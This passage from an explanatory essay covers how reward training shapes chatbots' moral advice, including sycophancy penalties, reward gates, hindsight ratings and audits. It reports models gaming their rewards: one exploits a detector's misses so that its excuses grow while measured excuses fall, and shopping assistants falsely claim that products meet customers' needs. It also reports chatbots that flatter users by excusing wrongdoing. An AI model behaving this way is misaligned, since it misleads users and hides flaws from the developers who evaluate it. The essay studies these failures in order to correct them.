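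The number of angry people can also be misleading. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests that a few people's condemnation can draw in others who see it, so a thousand angry reactions may not be a thousand independent judgments. Observers also overestimate how angry individuals are. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote their messages, and found that readers inferred more outrage than the writers reported. A reward model trained on readers' labels could learn to overestimate outrage too.

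Finally, anger is better evidence of a wrong when the person would also condemn the same conduct by someone on their own side. The preferences that Milli and colleagues collected were not this consistent. Ranking by them removed attacks on the reader's party but kept attacks on its opponents. The partner's anger about the debt would be stronger evidence if the partner would be just as angry at a close friend who hid a debt.

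## How can training use emotional signals without letting them settle what is right?

Developers who want a chatbot to comfort people can still use hearts, ratings and simulated moods in training. They can correct a bias in the reward, use feelings only to choose among replies that pass other tests, collect more informative feedback about feelings, or score moral quality separately. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from factual questions, dangerous requests, shopping and computer games, so applying it to moral advice is usually an inference.

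### The smallest penalty that stops excuses from growing

According to the covariance theorem, training makes excuses more common when their average weight, $m_1$, is larger than that of candid replies, $m_0$. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for false beliefs. They consider every policy that endorses a user's false belief no more often than the starting policy did. Among these, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. A developer can reach it by training as usual on a corrected reward,

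$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the reply endorses the user's belief and 0 if it does not. The penalty applies only when the belief is false. For moral advice, $A$ would mark replies that excuse the user, and the penalty would apply only when the user did something wrong.

The size of $\lambda$ follows from the odds. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of an excuse by $m_1/m_0$, and subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every excuse multiplies them by a further $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. The odds stay where they started if these two factors cancel out:

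$$e^{-\beta\lambda}\,\frac{m_1}{m_0} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, training already makes excuses rarer and $\lambda$ is zero.

In the hidden debt case, excusing scores 1.0 and criticizing scores 0.4, so at $\beta = 3$ the penalty $\lambda$ is $(3.0 - 1.2)/3 = 0.6$, the gap between the two rewards. With this penalty, the policy excuses the debt 30% of the time, as it did at the start, instead of the 72% it would reach without the penalty. Every excuse gets the same penalty, so training still favors well-written replies over clumsy ones within each group.

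When rewards vary within a group, the right penalty depends on how hard the developer trains. In the earlier example, 80% of the excuses are tactful and beat a candid reply 70% of the time, while the other 20% are crude and win 2% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an excuse's weight relative to a candid reply's is its odds of winning raised to the power $\beta$, so

$$\frac{m_1}{m_0} = 0.8\left(\frac{70}{30}\right)^{\beta} + 0.2\left(\frac{2}{98}\right)^{\beta}.$$

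Very weak training needs no penalty, because these excuses score slightly lower than candid replies on average. But at $\beta = 1$ the ratio is 1.87, so the penalty needed is $\log 1.87 = 0.63$. At $\beta = 3$ the ratio is 10.2, and the penalty needed rises to $(\log 10.2)/3 = 0.77$. If a developer sets the penalty once and later trains harder, it will therefore be too low.

The correction's target is also modest, since the policy still excuses the debt 30% of the time. Lowering that to 5% at $\beta = 3$ would take a penalty of about 1.3.

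Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps endorsement from growing on average. This could fail badly for moral advice. In the earlier example, which mixed hidden debts with damaged bicycles, ordinary training lowers the overall rate of excuses from 30% to 20%. Because the average did not grow, the penalty is zero, and users who hid a debt still get an excuse 72% of the time. A developer would need separate penalties for different kinds of confession, and would first have to decide which users did something wrong. Otherwise, the penalty would also discourage the chatbot from reassuring someone whose partner already knew about the debt.

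The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect endorsement. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) detected signs of sycophancy inside a reward model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Subtracting a penalty based on the probe made several open models less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

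They warn that endorsement is often implicit, and that a policy may learn to exploit a detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector misses one excuse in ten, perhaps those worded "anyone would have done the same". With the penalty of 0.6 at $\beta = 3$, the missed excuses keep their full reward, and the true share of excuses rises from 30% to 39%. But the detected share falls from 27% to 23%, so a developer who relied on the detector would think the advice had improved.

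### Penalizing a matching mood

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose penalizing a chatbot for mirroring a user's emotions. They worry that constant validation keeps young people from learning to manage distress themselves. Their reward is

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) - \lambda_S \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(E(x),E(y)) - \tau\big),$$

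where $E$ is a sentiment model that represents the emotional tone of a text as a list of numbers, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two such lists are. They suggest $\lambda_S = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$. A reply with a similarity of 0.8 to the user's message would lose 0.05 points. Below 0.3 there is no penalty, so the chatbot has no incentive to adopt the opposite mood.

This penalty measures how closely a reply matches the tone of the user's message, not whether it endorses what the user did. If the user writes miserably about the debt, a candid reply that offers fitting sympathy for months of shame may match that tone and lose reward. A breezy reply that excuses the user by saying "You're a wonderful partner, so stop worrying!" may avoid the penalty because its tone is different.

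Jiao and colleagues also propose a classifier that estimates how upset the user is. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the chatbot would drop emotional adjectives, avoid unconditional validation and stick to statements it can support with evidence. For calmer users, it would keep its ordinary warmth. They acknowledge that the system could respond insensitively to acute distress, and they call for overrides in a crisis. They have not tested any part of the design.

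Their written principles seem more promising than the penalty. Under one of them, an AI judge should prefer replies that separate feelings from facts and mark down those that confirm a distorted belief. A chatbot could then acknowledge the user's shame without agreeing that the shame justified the concealment.

### Letting feelings count only after other tests

Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn hearts, and it developed a habit of saying goodbye. As a remedy, they suggest optimizing for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of using a weighted combination of the two. They expect a helpfulness model to penalize a farewell repeated every turn, but not one given when the user is leaving. They have not tried this, and they mention only helpfulness, but a developer could add safety or moral soundness as conditions.

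The rule for combining scores can determine which reply ranks higher. Suppose the excusing reply scores 1.0 for the user's feelings and 0.3 for moral soundness, while the candid reply scores 0.4 and 0.8.

| Rule | Excusing reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Multiply the scores | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Count feelings only if soundness is at least 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |

Addition lets a large gain in comfort make up for a bad verdict. Multiplication makes this harder but still allows it, since an excuse with a soundness of 0.4 would score 0.40 and win. Only the third rule, a gate, prevents this completely.

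*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method OpenAI used to train GPT-5 on risky requests. One reward model scores helpfulness and another scores compliance with a written safety policy, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A severe violation gets a reward of zero, however helpful the response is. A refusal can still get a high reward if it includes an explanation and a useful alternative. Similarly, a candid reply could get an affective reward by comforting the user honestly.

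Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. On requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, the model with the new training was safer than the one trained to refuse, and it was about as safe on clearly malicious requests. The new training also made models more helpful. But the experiment did not include a model trained on the sum of the two scores, so it doesn't show how much multiplying them contributed. The policy also covers topics such as crime, sexual content and privacy, and would probably not catch an excuse for a hidden debt.

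*SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), a method for steering a chatbot through its prompts, gives zero reward to any reply that falls below a set threshold on a critical measure such as toxicity or violent content, regardless of the reply's quality.

Another approach limits average harm. Safe RLHF, as described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), learns a reward for helpfulness and a separate cost for harm, then maximizes the reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold, but notes that this still does not guarantee that each reply is safe. The mixture of debts and bicycles would meet a 25% limit on excuses because its overall rate is 20%, so the limit would do nothing for the users who hid a debt.

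A gate applies to every reply, but training can exploit its mistakes, so a gate that works well under moderate optimization can fail when a developer trains harder. Suppose 5% of excuses wrongly pass the gate and keep a reward of 1.0, the other excuses get 0, and candid replies get 0.4. If excuses start at 30% of replies, their share falls to about 20% at $\beta = 3$. With stronger optimization, at $\beta = 10$, it rises to about 90%, and nearly all of those excuses wrongly passed the gate.

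### Asking later, and asking other people

When users rate advice immediately, they have to predict how it will turn out, and a chatbot can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to improve this feedback with hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator sees the result before rating the advice. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so false claims no longer improve the rating.

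The researchers trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, while simulated customers had to ask about them. Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but made their actual outcomes worse. One assistant falsely claimed that two products met a customer's requirement for 8K resolution, while the assistant trained with hindsight said that none did.

They then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their requirement, and buyers could return it. The outcome score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one cheaply.

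| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have thought the two assistants were about equally good. Training with hindsight also slightly reduced sycophancy on one benchmark, from 68.5% for the original model to 66.7%, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 70.0%.

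Hindsight corrects users' mistaken predictions about their own interests. But like a reward for long-term satisfaction, it leaves out a partner who never discovers the debt. A developer could simulate the partner too, but would have to tell the simulated partner facts that the real one might never learn.

The partner's feelings would be useful evidence, but they should not settle the verdict either. If a user hid savings to leave a violent partner, that partner's fury would count against good advice. Adding up everyone's feelings has another problem, because a user's relief of +5 would outweigh a partner's hurt of −4. It would be safer to use a third party's reaction to identify interests the reply overlooked, then judge separately whether those interests should change the advice.

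Raters could also name their emotion and give a reason for it instead of reporting a single number. A rater who writes "Angry, because the partner is making plans with money that isn't there" cites a fact in the story, while one who writes "Uneasy, because this reminds me of my divorce" describes incidental affect, which a developer can set aside. The developer could test the first reason by changing the fact. If the anger is about the deception, it should disappear in a version where the partner already knew there was no money. This check is necessary because people sometimes invent reasons, as some of Wheatley and Haidt's hypnotized participants did when they became suspicious of a blameless student.

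### Scoring moral quality directly

Developers can also define a moral reward explicitly. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) argues for combining such rewards with reward models learned from preferences. Explicit rewards are transparent and take few resources to apply, but they are simple and, unlike learned rewards, cannot adapt to different users. Learned rewards are harder to control, and their values are implicit.

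Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games released in 2021, was an early test of explicit moral rewards. Researchers labeled the morally significant actions in the games. The agent estimated the future reward of each action, called its Q-value, and favored actions with high values. The researchers lowered the Q-values of actions that a classifier trained on everyday moral judgments flagged as immoral.

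Sagar, in *Patronus*, replaces the single moral score with five, based on Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt helped develop. The theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The adjusted value of an action $a$ is

$$Q'(a) = Q(a) - \gamma \sum_i w_i\,(\text{vice}_i - \text{virtue}_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of each concern and $\gamma$ is the strength of the adjustment. Across five games, agents trained this way completed 6.3% of the game on average, compared with 6.6% for agents without moral training. For each percentage point completed, their vice score was 0.03 instead of 0.09. The older classifier did not help by this measure, with a vice score of 0.10.

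Sagar used a language model to label the actions, and used the same labels for training and evaluation. The labels were very consistent across three runs, but when Sagar checked 150 of them, 19% were entirely wrong. When a warning message in the game *Enchanter* stopped the player from entering a dangerous area, the model labeled this as an act of care by the player. One agent exploited this error especially heavily. Excluding that game almost eliminated the apparent gain in virtue, but the reduction in vice remained.

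The formula also lets virtues cancel out vices. With equal weights, one point of care offsets one point of betrayal. If the formula were used to score advice, a reply that excuses the user could offset its disregard for the partner with kindness to the user, as it can when weighted scores are added.

Perhaps an AI judge should reward good moral arguments instead of labels. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma model in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfill both competing duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair for quality, in both orders, and its preferences became the reward.

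The judge seemed reasonable before training. On arguments written by people, it agreed with human raters on 78.5% of the pairs where it gave the same answer in both orders. But training mainly taught the model to sound prescriptive. The model used words such as "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "though" less often. Of the language features that changed consistently, the reward favored "must" and similar words most strongly.

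| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options switch order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive and consistent, but its moral judgment was no better. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may adopt the easiest available premise, the one in the user's message. If a user says they hid a debt to protect their partner from worry, such a model might firmly conclude that protecting one's partner is a duty.

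The experiment used only one size of model and one run of each version of the training. Two variants of the training, one of which used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, also made the model more consistent without improving its judgment. Showing the untrained model four carefully chosen examples reduced its siding with the storyteller to 26.8% but raised its acceptance of users' framing to 29.0%. Explicit moral rewards therefore have surface proxies too, since a policy can learn to sound principled just as it can learn to sound warm.

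### An audit that separates tone from conduct

A team could test any of these remedies with minimal pairs, pairs of texts that differ in only one respect. In a tone pair, the conduct stays the same while the emotional language changes. One user writes, "I never told my partner about the debt, and I feel sick about it," and another writes, "I never told my partner about the debt, and I'm having a great week." The verdict on the concealment should be the same.

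In a conduct pair, the emotional language stays the same while the act changes, so the verdict should change too. For example, "I never told my partner about the debt, and I feel sick about it" becomes "I told my partner about the debt right away, and I feel sick about it." A model that condemned everything would pass every tone pair and fail every conduct pair, so the team needs both kinds to measure consistency and validity separately.

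People who do not supply the affective signal should decide the correct verdicts before the team runs any model. They should also check that each edit changed only what it was meant to change. If they disagree about a verdict, the team should report that case separately instead of using the majority verdict.

The stories should cover all four combinations of strong or weak feeling with wrong or acceptable conduct. For each story, the team can have the reward model score warm and cold versions of both verdicts, as in the earlier four-reply test. With dozens of replies of each kind, the team could compare the highest scores as well as the averages. The team should then test the policy before and after training, at several levels of optimization pressure, and over several turns in which the user pushes back.

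The results should appear separately for each combination. In this invented example, each figure is the share of correct verdicts.

| Stories | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feeling, wrong | 80% | 92% |
| Strong feeling, acceptable | 78% | 88% |
| Weak feeling, wrong | 70% | 52% |
| Weak feeling, acceptable | 88% | 96% |
| Average | 79% | 82% |

Average accuracy improves by three points, but accuracy on wrongs that arouse little feeling falls by 18. With 100 stories in each row, the margin of error on the 52% figure is about 10 points either way, so the team would need several hundred per row to detect smaller changes.

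The team should score warmth separately, and only among replies with the correct verdict. Yuan and colleagues similarly measured helpfulness only among safe answers, so that a helpful but unsafe answer could not raise the score. The team should also keep the audit stories out of training and write new ones regularly, because a policy trained on them could learn the answers without judging conduct any better. If a real audit produced the results in the table, the team should fix the drop in the third row before releasing the trained model, even though the model's average is higher.
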